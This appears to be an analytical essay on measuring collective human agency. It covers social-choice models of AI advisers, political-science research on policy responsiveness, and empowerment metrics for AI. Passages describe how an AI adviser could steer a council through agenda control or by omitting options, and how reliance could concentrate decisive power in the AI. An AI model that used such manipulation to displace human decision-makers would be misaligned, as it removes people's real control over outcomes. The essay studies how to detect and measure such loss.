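Moon and Boudreaux built their RAND model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to measure collective human agency. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on their report, paraphrases this as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are (those that would stop being decisive if they lost any member), and who belongs to them. The same metrics could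 be used for a hospital board or an army staff, and tracking them over time might reveal that a slow loss of agency was speeding up.

They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Disenfranchisement removes humans from decisions, enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, and agenda control lets AI systems shape the options that humans see. The effects of the first two are easy to calculate for the council if it keeps deciding by majority.

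| Who votes | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Places held by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 3 | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Two humans | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| One human | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Three humans and one AI | 4 | 3 | 9 of 12 |
| Two humans and one AI | 3 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| One human and two AIs | 3 | 2 | 2 of 6 |

None of these columns is enough on its own. Abolishing two of the three seats leaves the remaining coalition entirely human. Giving an AI a fourth vote makes the minimal coalitions larger, which could be mistaken for broader participation. In the last row, the two AIs can together decide everything without the human. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would forbid the council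 in the last row.

Agenda control is harder to detect, since it doesn't change anyone's vote. Suppose the council must choose between a park, a library and a pool. One member ranks them in that order, another prefers library, then pool, then park, and the third prefers pool, then park, then library. By two votes to one, the park beats the library, the library beats the pool and the pool beats the park. If the adviser decides which two options the council compares first, with the winner facing the third, it can get any result. To get the park, it starts with the library against the pool, and the library wins but then loses to the park. Every member votes honestly, and the minimal coalitions are still the three human pairs.

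The AI adviser could also leave out an option, and people would then not even know about it, as Boudreaux says in his interview with RAND. Five possible budgets make ten pairs. If the adviser shortlists two budgets, the members are decisive only over the one pair the adviser chose.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and want organisations to monitor how far away it is. Taken literally, the description also fits a human dictator, or an assembly of all humanity that could act only by unanimous vote, where the single minimal coalition would be everybody. Interpreting the end state therefore also requires knowing the coalition's size and membership.

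The number of coalitions also doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Bhutan's kings, for example, gave up absolute rule voluntarily. Boudreaux expects the loss to be permanent because the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These reasons seem good, but they are predictions about AI systems and institutions, and they don't follow from the mathematics.

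### Counting the adviser

Under the council's rules, each member's Penrose-Banzhaf score is 1/2 at every level of reliance, and the adviser's is 0. The minimal decisive coalitions are the three human pairs, so even at ε = 1 the council would satisfy any requirement for human participation based only on the rules. The Washington Stand describes a similar case, in which an algorithm decides on a bank loan but a human signature still appears on the form.

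To count effective influence, a researcher has to add the adviser to the list of players and find out how the members' votes depend on it. On any given question, there are three possibilities:

- If at least two members follow the recommendation, the adviser alone is decisive.
- If one member follows it, the adviser in effect has her seat, and it can settle the question together with either of the others. Those two can also settle it without the adviser.
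- If nobody follows it, the minimal coalitions are the three human pairs.

At ε = 0.5 these happen 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. If the adviser is indifferent and members are equally likely to want yes or no, the adviser is decisive with probability 0.5 + 0.375/2 = 0.688, the same as its power by Dahl's formula. Each member's own preference is decisive with probability 0.188. At ε = 0.9 the adviser's probability rises to 0.986 and each member's falls below 0.01. At ε = 1 three people still vote, but the adviser is the only minimal coalition and is decisive for everything, which is Moon and Boudreaux's end state.

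Partial credit would hide the change, because the recursive measure gives out two points of credit in every council vote, whether two winners get 1 each or three get 2/3 each. Each member's average credit is therefore 2/3 at every value of ε, even if one weights the patterns by how often they occur. The members' votes do help to cause the outcome, as Abizadeh and Vetta say. But at ε = 1 the adviser determines the votes, so a measure of human influence has to trace the causes back one step further. Sharing out credit when votes depend on one another in this way is part of the wider problem of dividing causation between humans and AI.

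Finding ε from the minutes would be difficult, since a faithful adviser's advice matches the council's decisions even if nobody reads it. Comparing the days when the adviser said yes with the days when it said no would repeat the mistake about the man praying for rain. A researcher would do better to change the recommendation on some practice questions, keep everything else the same, and count how many votes change. This kind of experiment would fit well in what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which RAND is developing and which could assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

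People could still disagree about whether the council's members have power at ε = 1. The rules would let any two members outvote the adviser if they both decided to. Someone who defines power by what people are able to do might say that the pairs are as decisive as ever and have stopped using their power. I think the answer depends on whether the members could still form their own judgment.

If council members have forgotten how to read a budget, they can reject the adviser's plan but have no way to choose a better one. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. A council that rehearsed a few decisions without its adviser would learn which pairs of members could take a decision back from it.

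## Asking whether outcomes follow what people prefer

A list of decisive coalitions shows who could settle a question, but not whether outcomes depend on what people want. Under a second family of measures, people have influence to the degree that outcomes would be different if their preferences were different. Suppose most of a city's residents want late buses, and the city runs them. To find out whether the residents influence the timetable, one would ask what the timetable would be if none of them wanted late buses.

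This approach counts residents' influence on the bus timetable however their wishes reach it. They might vote out a mayor or write angry letters, or they might do nothing because the manager of the bus company reads surveys. The approach therefore suits effective influence, since it would detect a loss of influence even if every vote, office and procedure stayed the same.

The political theorist Sean Ingham defends an idea of this kind for whole electorates in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013). He starts from William Riker's objection that if voting can't reveal a will of the people, there is nothing for a government to obey. The council's choice between a park, a library and a pool shows the difficulty, since whichever the council picks, two of its three members would rather have something else. But if any two members came to rank the same option first, that option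 would beat both of the others in whatever order the adviser put them, provided everyone voted honestly and nobody followed the adviser's recommendations. Each of the three pairs could therefore get what it wanted if its members agreed, and all three pairs are in this position at once.

In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time, whether or not there is a popular will. His article *Social Choice and Popular Control* includes a model in which politicians only redistribute money. Some majority would gain from changing any given division, but majorities can still exercise control. This helps researchers because there is usually an answer to whether the outcome would have changed if a particular group had wanted something else, even when there is no answer to whether the majority got what it wanted.

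### Congruence, correlation and responsiveness

Congruence is the match between outcomes and what people prefer, whatever causes it. Correlation here means that a policy is more likely when more people want it. Responsiveness is how much outcomes would change if people's preferences changed. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Three hypothetical towns each decide ten questions in a year. In every town, most residents want yes on five questions and no on the other five.

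- In Ashby, one rich family makes all the decisions. It happens to agree with most residents on nine questions, and on the tenth it says yes when they want no.
- In Birley, the residents vote, but a yes needs a two-thirds majority. Only two of the five popular proposals get one.
- In Corton, the mayor tosses a coin before each decision to choose between obeying the residents and obeying a lobby, which opposes whatever most residents want.

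| Town | Congruence: decisions that match the majority's wishes | Correlation: how much more often yes wins when most residents want it | Responsiveness: how much more often yes would win if all residents wanted it than if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (rich family) | 90% | 80 points | 0 points |
| Birley (two-thirds rule) | 70% | 40 points | 100 points |
| Corton (coin toss) | 50% on average | 0 points on average | 50 points |

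The last column shows what happens when the residents change their minds while the family's tastes and the lobby's positions stay fixed. Ashby has the best scores for congruence and correlation, but its residents have no influence. A researcher who looked only at the correlation in Corton would conclude that nobody listened to the residents, although they decide half the questions.

Political scientists use these words less consistently. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, notes that "congruence" has meant a correlation, a distance and a simple match with the majority. He and many others work with the equation

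Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

where β is how steeply policy rises with public support, α is a constant, and e is everything else. They call β responsiveness, but what they estimate is an association, as in the middle column of the table. It measures responsiveness in the sense used here only if nothing in e rises and falls with what people want. In Ashby, the family's tastes do exactly that.

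### Whose wishes American policy follows

In the best-known test of this kind, the political scientist Martin Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from opinion surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in US federal policy. He estimated support for each change at the 10th percentile of income (people poorer than nine tenths of the population), the 50th and the 90th. Then he checked whether the government made the change within four years. He also recorded whether 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change.

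In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page put middle-income people's preferences, affluent people's preferences and interest groups' positions into a single statistical model. Each predicted policy on its own, but when all three were included, the estimated effect of middle-income people's preferences fell almost to zero. The chance that the government would adopt a change was around 30% whether few or many middle-income people favoured it. That chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and by a similar amount when interest groups moved from strong opposition to strong support. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

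Gilens and Page accept that average citizens often get the policies they want. Middle-income and affluent Americans want much the same things, so when the affluent get their way, the middle often does too. They call this democracy by coincidence. In the table's terms, this would be high congruence and high correlation with no responsiveness.

Several researchers doubted that the data could show so much. Bashir (2015) pointed out that Gilens and Page were making claims about causes, and that the two income groups' preferences were highly correlated. His simulation suggested that their test could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page published a response. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reviewed the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. On those, the rich won 53% of the time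 and the middle 47%.

That score makes domination by the affluent seem less likely, but it is weak evidence that the middle has influence. Both groups would also have won about half the time if the government had decided each of the 185 questions by coin toss. Or the government might have followed business lobbies, which sided sometimes with one group and sometimes with the other.

Another reply concerns how people rank policies. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns noticed that the policies most popular with the middle are typically also the most popular with the affluent, even when the levels of support differ. For example, one policy might have the support of 80% of the affluent and 65% of the middle, and another 60% and 45%. A government that started with the policy the affluent liked best would also be starting with the middle's favourite. Enns found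 that even on issues where the two groups' support diverged, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle and ignored the affluent. He calls this coincidental representation, and suggests it as one reason the middle has not rebelled.

Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that policy doesn't match middle-class preferences often enough to keep the middle class satisfied. His data give this some support, because even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Enns agrees in his reply, *Reconsidering the Middle*, that coincidental representation can be worrying, and says he and Gilens disagree about how much of it there is and what follows from it. However, measuring the coincidence more exactly would not settle how much influence the middle has. The residents of Ashby,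 for example, get their way nine times out of ten, but only while the family's tastes stay close to theirs.

### A paradox in the surveys

In his earlier work, Gilens had tried to deal with the overlap by keeping only the questions on which one income group's support was more than 10 percentage points higher than another's. For the poorest and the most affluent of his three groups, this left 723 questions, on which policy seemed to follow the preferences of the affluent and to have no relation to those of the poor.

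Enns argues in his 2026 article that this method creates a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Four invented policies show how this can happen.

| Which group is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The affluent | 40% | 60% | 40% |
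| The poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 35% |

For the two policies that the affluent like more, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points when support rises by 20 points in both groups. The same is true of the two policies that the poor like more. But a line fitted to all four policies is flat for the poor and rises by 10 points for the affluent. The poor seem to have no influence because the policies they support most are also the ones they like more than the affluent do, and those are slightly less likely to pass. In Gilens's data, too, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises, both for the policies that the affluent like more and for those they like less.

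To test the explanation, Enns simulated a government that gave the preferences of the poor and the affluent equal weight, 0.164 on his scale. He generated 1,000 sets of data and analysed them as Gilens had. The typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found for the real government. Other researchers had used preference gaps between men and women to conclude that American policy ignores or moves against what women want. Enns traces those results to the same paradox.

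His correction doesn't show that the poor have influence. When he removed the paradox and simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the method still gave the poor an estimate of 0.31 and the affluent 0.32. A government that listened only to the poor produced nearly identical figures. Support among the poor correlates with support among the affluent at 0.84 across all the questions, and still at 0.60 on those where there is a gap, so the data can't separate the two groups. The council's minutes have the same problem when its adviser is faithful.

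Another pattern in the data is harder to interpret. At a given level of support among the poor, the odds of adoption were about three times as high when the affluent supported a policy more than the poor did. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), who discussed the article with Enns in a blog post, says this sounds close to what people already took from Gilens. Enns doubts that it shows an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favoured cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. If this difference made the cut more likely, it did so against the wishes of most affluent people. Enns also finds it absurd to suppose that politicians follow the gap between the two groups' support, because politicians don't have the figures. Perhaps these policies were adopted because business lobbies or billionaires also wanted them.

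The extra chance of adoption is part of the affluent's influence if it would have followed their preferences had they changed their minds. In that case, Enns's simulated government, which includes that extra chance, isn't treating the two groups equally. If the extra chance comes from lobbies that happen to want similar policies, it is another coincidence. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. They also can't show much about the very rich, since a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

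### The public as a whole

Comparing the whole public with organised interests is easier, because their positions are almost uncorrelated. In Enns's comparison, using the 1,779 questions, the estimate was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business was too small to be statistically reliable, and Enns says nobody can know whether this is the true model. This result is still the more relevant one for collective human influence, which depends first on whether outcomes follow people's wishes at all, and only then on whose wishes they follow.

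Comparing American states is useful because different publics face the same question. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated support in each state for 39 policies, on matters such as abortion, health care and education. Policy was highly responsive, meaning that a state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its people wanted it. Yet state policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. American states seem to be something like Birley, where public support matters a great deal but a bare majority often isn't enough. Measuring only congruence would have made their citizens look much less influential than they are.

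Caughey and Warshaw (2018) followed US states from 1936 to 2014 in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*. When a state's public became more liberal, its policy later did too, but gradually, so large changes took many years. Much of this happened without a change in the party in power, apparently because politicians already in office adapted. Because opinion moved first, it is less likely that policy was driving it. But a common cause, such as a recession or a campaign by wealthy donors, could have moved first the public and then the legislature, and leaders can also shape opinion before they act on it.

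Research on whether policy favours richer citizens has produced mixed results. Enns cites work, including a systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard (2024), showing that any differences depend on factors such as the place, the policy and the party in power, and that policy is sometimes closer to what middle-income or even poor citizens want. He also cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington that used votes instead of surveys. They compared how California legislators voted on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer neighbourhoods were less well represented. People's votes on an actual law are probably better evidence of what they want than their answers to a pollster, but these comparisons are still only correlations.

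### Changing who has a say

Researchers can't give a nation new preferences, but sometimes a reform changes whose preferences count without changing the preferences themselves. If a government ignored what voters want, giving the vote to people who want different things would not change policy. If the reform reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to local politics, the places it has not reached show what would have happened without it. Lobbies, recessions and persuasive politicians should then affect both kinds of place about equally, so they can't explain a difference in policy between them.

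Brazil carried out such a reform almost by accident. Its paper ballots made voters write down a candidate's name or number, and many people who read and wrote poorly spoiled theirs. In 1998, towns with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic machines, and smaller towns kept paper. Thomas Fujiwara (2015) compared otherwise very similar towns on either side of this line in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*. The machines reduced the share of wasted votes by more than ten percentage points, and most of the votes saved came from less educated people.

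The rest of the country soon got the machines too, so the change came earlier to states with more people in large towns. Fujiwara found that as the machines spread, states shifted spending towards health care, on which poor Brazilians particularly depend. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while better educated mothers did not. This is strong evidence that the state governments responded to the new voters, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have followed the same timetable and helped only less educated mothers.

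In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), Grant Miller compares American states that gave women the vote at different times. He reports that local spending on public health rose suddenly after women could vote, and that the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, entirely because fewer children died of infections that cleanliness helps to prevent. States chose when to let women vote, so those that did so early may also have cared more about children's health. Such concern is less likely to explain a sudden change, but this evidence is still weaker than the evidence from Brazil's arbitrary line.

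Since the mid-1990s, Indian law has reserved the post of village council head for women in a third of councils, chosen at random. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and used villagers' complaints to find out what men and women wanted. In both states, women complained about drinking water more than men did, and councils with a reserved post invested more in it than other councils. Women complained about roads more than men did in West Bengal, where councils with a reserved post invested more in roads, and less than men did in Rajasthan, where those councils invested less.

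This experiment is weaker evidence of voters' influence than the other two. The same villagers could vote whether or not the post was reserved for a woman, so if heads had only done what voters wanted, reserving it would have changed nothing. But women's wishes had more effect when the head was a woman, so the head's own preferences matter as well as the voters'.

All three studies measure the effect of giving some people more say. They don't measure how much influence people have in total, and adding their results together wouldn't give that total. But the same design could measure a loss of influence. If a government introduced AI advisers to its local councils in random order, researchers could test whether decisions followed residents' wishes less closely in the councils that got the advisers first.

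### When the whole council changes its mind

On the council of three, the calculation is simple. Suppose all three members want no, and then all three come to want yes. If the adviser is indifferent, its recommendation stays the same. The change of mind changes the outcome only if nobody follows the recommendation, which has probability (1 − ε)³, or if exactly one member does, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)². The chance of a yes therefore rises by

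q(ε) = (1 − ε)³ + 3ε(1 − ε)²

When the members change their minds and favor yes, a faithful adviser changes its recommendation to match, so they all vote yes whether they follow the adviser or ignore it.

| Reliance ε | Rise in the chance of yes, indifferent adviser | Rise in the chance of yes, faithful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.972 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.896 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
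| 0.9 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an indifferent adviser, members lose collective influence slowly at first. Members who follow a tenth of the recommendations keep 97% of it, because two members who think for themselves can outvote one who doesn't. The loss is fastest around ε = 0.5. If reliance rose gradually from zero, yearly checks of the council might show almost no loss for a long time and then a steep fall in influence.

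Individual members lose influence sooner than the group does. If a member's colleagues are equally likely to want yes or no, her switch from no to yes raises the chance of a yes by 0.5 at ε = 0 and by 0.384 at ε = 0.2. She has lost almost a quarter of her influence, while a united council loses about a tenth at the same level of reliance. The adviser's power also depends on how united the members are. At ε = 0.5, it is 0.688 when members are equally likely to want yes or no, but 1 − q, or 0.5, against a unanimous council.

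The figures for the indifferent adviser hold for any adviser whose recommendations don't depend on what the members want, even one they would be happy with. Suppose an adviser has fixed preferences that happen to match the majority's nine times out of ten. At ε = 1, the council's decisions are 90% congruent, but the members have no influence over them. This is coincidental representation, and the minutes would look much like those of a council whose faithful adviser had a few lapses.

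With the faithful adviser, responsiveness stays at 1 even when no member uses her own judgment, because the adviser's recommendation depends on what the members want. This differs from the case of the man who prays for rain, whose prayers seem effective only if we let the forecast change along with them, even though it doesn't depend on them. By this measure the members have lost no influence, and it would be odd to insist that they had lost all of it because they stopped checking advice that was always right.

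The result doesn't show how much the members now depend on the adviser staying faithful. It may have learned what they want from a survey five years ago, and would then look faithful only until they changed their minds. To find out, a researcher would have to pick questions on which the members had recently changed their minds and see whether the recommendations changed too. Even if the adviser passed this test, its supplier might later replace it with an indifferent one. If the members relied on the new adviser as much as before, responsiveness would fall from 1 to 0.896 in a council at ε = 0.2 and from 1 to 0 in a council at ε = 1, although both councils would have scored 1 the day before.

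## Measuring what people are able to attain

Responsiveness concerns one change of mind at a time, such as the council's members switching from wanting no to wanting yes. A third family of measures covers every goal people might have, and treats influence as the range of goals a person could reach, whatever they want now. A woman who wants to spend the evening at home will do so even if somebody has locked her front door. But she has more influence over her evening if the door is unlocked, because she could also go to the cinema or to her sister's.

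Measuring what people are able to attain doesn't require finding out what they currently want, which was a major difficulty in the research on American policy. The measure also includes influence that people have but never use. However, the researcher has to know what would happen in many situations that may never arise.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that any animal or robot would benefit from increasing. They noticed that sugar, status and money are all forms of control. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Counting the available actions would not measure this control, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

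They counted information instead. Suppose an observer sees only the state of the world after someone has acted. The more the observer can work out about what the person did, the more difference the action made. The mutual information between actions and later states, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the state S carries about the action A. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use the largest value that any pattern of actions could produce. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel:

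Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing A

A light switch that works has a capacity of 1 bit, because anyone who sees the light knows which of two positions the switch is in. A disconnected switch has a capacity of 0. If a faulty switch does the opposite of what it should one time in four, someone who sees the light on can be only 75% sure that the switch is on. The remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × log₂(4) + 0.75 × log₂(4/3) = 0.81 bits, so the capacity is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If a person can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes, the capacity is log₂ k bits, or 3 bits for eight outcomes.

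Capacity measures causal influence. If a man prays for rain mostly on days when it rains, the mutual information between his prayers and the rain is high, but his capacity to influence the rain is zero, because praying on a dry day would not make it rain.

Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make one of your neurons fire but never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. This rule makes sense for a robot learning to use its arms, but it seems wrong for collective human influence, since nineteenth-century factory owners affected the climate without noticing. Later researchers often measure effects on the state of the world instead.

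*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines another measure, called POWER. It is how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck with one outcome expects 1/2, an agent who can choose between two expects 2/3, and an agent who can choose among three expects 3/4. Each extra option raises the expected value, but by less than the one before.

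### From goals to power

Both measures assume that people make perfect use of their options. Heitzig and Potham drop this assumption. They proposed their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). They want AI systems to increase human power, so they need a measure of it that an AI system could calculate. They also object that channel capacity doesn't clearly correspond to people's ability to reach goals. Their approach draws on the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities.

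A goal can be treated as a set of states of the world. For example, a person's goal of being at her sister's by eight is the set of all states in which she is there by eight, whatever the weather and whoever is prime minister.

The next step is to calculate C, the person's capability to attain each goal. If the goal already holds, C = 1. If it doesn't and nothing more can happen, C = 0. Otherwise, C is the average of its values in the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced for delay. With γ = 0.9 per hour, a goal she is certain to reach in two hours has C = 0.81. If she has an even chance of reaching it then, and none later, C = 0.405.

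These probabilities depend on a model of what she would actually do if she had that goal. A bus she could catch adds nothing if she can't read the timetable. In the 2025 version, people sometimes act from habit and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. They also expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't promised not to do. Heitzig and Potham say this last assumption is "not for realism" and that they included it to give the AI a reason to make promises. Anyone measuring people's power rather than steering an AI would have to replace it with evidence about what people expect. The 2026 version leaves the model of behaviour open.

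Finally, they combine the capabilities for all the goals on a list into one figure for individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where Σ adds up the values for every goal and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If someone can be sure of reaching any one of k goals, I = log₂ k, the same as the channel capacity.

### What the axioms rule out

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. The main axiom for capability is that only the probabilities of what happens matter, so a legal right that a person would never manage to use does not count. The axioms still allow many formulas for C, and they call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic. The axioms for combining goals are stricter.

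| Axiom for individual power | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Giving important goals more weight than trivial ones |
| Strict increase | A score that stays the same when one goal becomes easier and none becomes harder |
| Independence | Letting a goal that is equally easy in two situations affect which one ranks higher |
| Unreachable goals don't count | Averages, which would fall whenever someone added an impossible goal to the list |
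| Preference for reliability | Treating an even chance of each of four goals as equal to a sure choice between two |
| Delay invariance | A ranking that changes when the same delay reduces every capability |
| Additivity | Scoring two unrelated choices at anything other than the sum of their separate scores |

The first four axioms lead to a sum over goals. The preference for reliability requires a curve that gets steeper as C rises, and delay invariance makes that curve a power of C. Additivity produces the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose freely between two jobs and among three flats has six possible combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

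The axioms don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If there are k possible outcomes, each of them a goal, a person who can choose any of them has log₂ k bits of power. If one outcome happens whatever she does, she has 0. If the outcome is random whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Setting ζ = 2 makes this −log₂ k, so the scale extends equally far above and below 0. Heitzig and Potham also point out that ζ = 2 simplifies some related formulas. Both arguments appeal to mathematical neatness, and nobody has tested whether 2 matches people's judgments about who has more power.

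### Menus, mistakes and promises

The new measure differs most from channel capacity when people are likely to make mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an AI decides how many options to offer someone who tends to choose the right one but sometimes doesn't. A number β describes how well she chooses. Her chance of picking the option she wants from a menu of k is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so longer menus lead to more mistakes. The best length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). These are the results for β = 3 and ζ = 2:

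| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Individual power, in bits | Channel capacity, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Channel capacity keeps rising as the menu gets longer because it depends only on what the diner could choose if she made no mistakes. Individual power falls once the menu gets too long, which is more sensible. But with the menu that maximizes individual power, she still gets the wrong dish nearly half the time. Many people would prefer to choose from five dishes and usually get the right one. A larger ζ would favour shorter menus.

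The measure also gives an AI a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, her capability for either goal is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once. It rises to 0.96 if the AI asks her to confirm the order and starts again whenever her two answers differ. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay and repetition would reduce her capability more than preventing further mistakes would raise it.

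Promises matter because people plan around them. Suppose a lift has two unlabelled buttons, one that always goes to the first floor and one that always goes to the second. Its channel capacity is 1 bit. But someone who has never used it reaches the floor she wants only half the time, so her power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. Labels would raise her power to 1 bit without changing how the lift works. Similarly, an AI can increase people's power by committing itself to respond to orders in a known way.

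### The council's two goals

The council has two possible goals, yes and no. This calculation of its three members' power as a group assumes that they all share the same goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote. For simplicity, it leaves out discounting and the goal of staying in the present state, although Heitzig and Potham's definition requires every state to satisfy some goal. If the adviser is indifferent, the members always get what they want when their own judgment decides the vote, and half the time otherwise. Their capability for either goal is therefore C = (1 + q)/2, where q is their responsiveness.

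| Reliance ε | Responsiveness q | Capability C | Power, log₂(2C²), in bits | Channel capacity, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.514 | −0.92 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

All three measures rank these councils in the same order, but they differ in how large a loss they show. At ε = 0.5, the members have lost half their responsiveness but more than four fifths of their power and of their channel capacity. One headline could therefore report that people had lost 50% of their influence, and another 80%, for the same council.

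Even the sign of the result depends on the value of ζ and on which goals are included, and facts about the council don't determine either choice. At ε = 0.5, the members' power would be 0.58 bits with ζ = 1 and −0.25 bits with ζ = 3. Adding the goal of staying put would change the −1 in the last row to 0.58.

The channel capacities in the table are calculated with the members' wishes as the input. If votes were the input, the capacity would be 1 bit at every value of ε, because three people free to vote as they liked could always produce either result. That capacity would be another measure of formal influence.

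A group's power can also differ from the sum of its members' power. At ε = 0, one member gets her way 75% of the time, which gives her 0.17 bits of power. The individual power of three such members adds up to 0.51 bits, but the council as a whole has 1 bit.

### Who writes the list of goals

The council's list of goals is short, but a list for a whole society would be enormous, and the choice of what to include could change the result. Suppose a government abolishes elections in which citizens chose among four parties, but lets them paint their front doors any of a hundred colours instead of only brown. If citizens as a group could reliably decide each of these, they would lose 2 bits and gain 6.6. This follows from neutrality, because a neutral measure can't count the choice of a government as more important than the choice of a colour.

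*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges the problem, warning that a list of goals can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variations than others, and that people could manipulate the list. It suggests instead making every possible state of the world a goal. The score would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states, so a model that recorded the colour of every door would have the same fault. The same researchers had rejected a similar idea in 2025, partly because refining the model would cause trouble.

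Heitzig and Potham mention a possible extension that would give more weight to the goals people are more likely to have. I think any workable version for a whole society would need something like it. But researchers would then have to find out what people want, and the measure would lose one of its main advantages.

The measure also needs a model of the world that predicts what would happen if people pursued goals they have never pursued. Economists can estimate what would happen if petrol cost more, because its price has often changed, but nobody has comparable evidence about what would happen if most citizens wanted to shut down their country's data centres. Heitzig and Potham worry that an AI might engage in "wishful thinking" by settling on a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of human behaviour. A government that reported on its own citizens' power would be tempted to do the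 same.

### Trials in small worlds and with language models

For now, exact calculation is practical only in small models whose events never loop back to an earlier state. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested an approximate method in a simulated grid with one robot, one human and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it didn't know where the human wanted to go. Pursuing the measure can therefore lead to helpful behaviour in one very simple world, but the experiment didn't test whether the measure gives sensible scores for people in the real world.

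Researchers have tested empowerment in more realistic settings, but mostly for AI agents. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated effective empowerment, which is how much information the actions an agent actually took, rather than the most informative ones it could have taken, carried about later states. In simple puzzles, their estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. They then compared four models browsing copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of website, agents with more empowerment also did better at their tasks.

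The failures are at least as useful for measuring human influence. On the shopping site, empowerment and success were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. On the copy of Reddit, a discussion site, the model Qwen had a high empowerment score because it went to outside websites in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest empowerment scores because they kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages.

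A society could similarly score well if an angry public made its government change policies constantly. People's actions would carry a lot of information about what happened next, even if nobody got anything they wanted. Measuring people's capability to reach goals should be less vulnerable to this problem, because an unpredictable response doesn't help anyone reach a particular goal.

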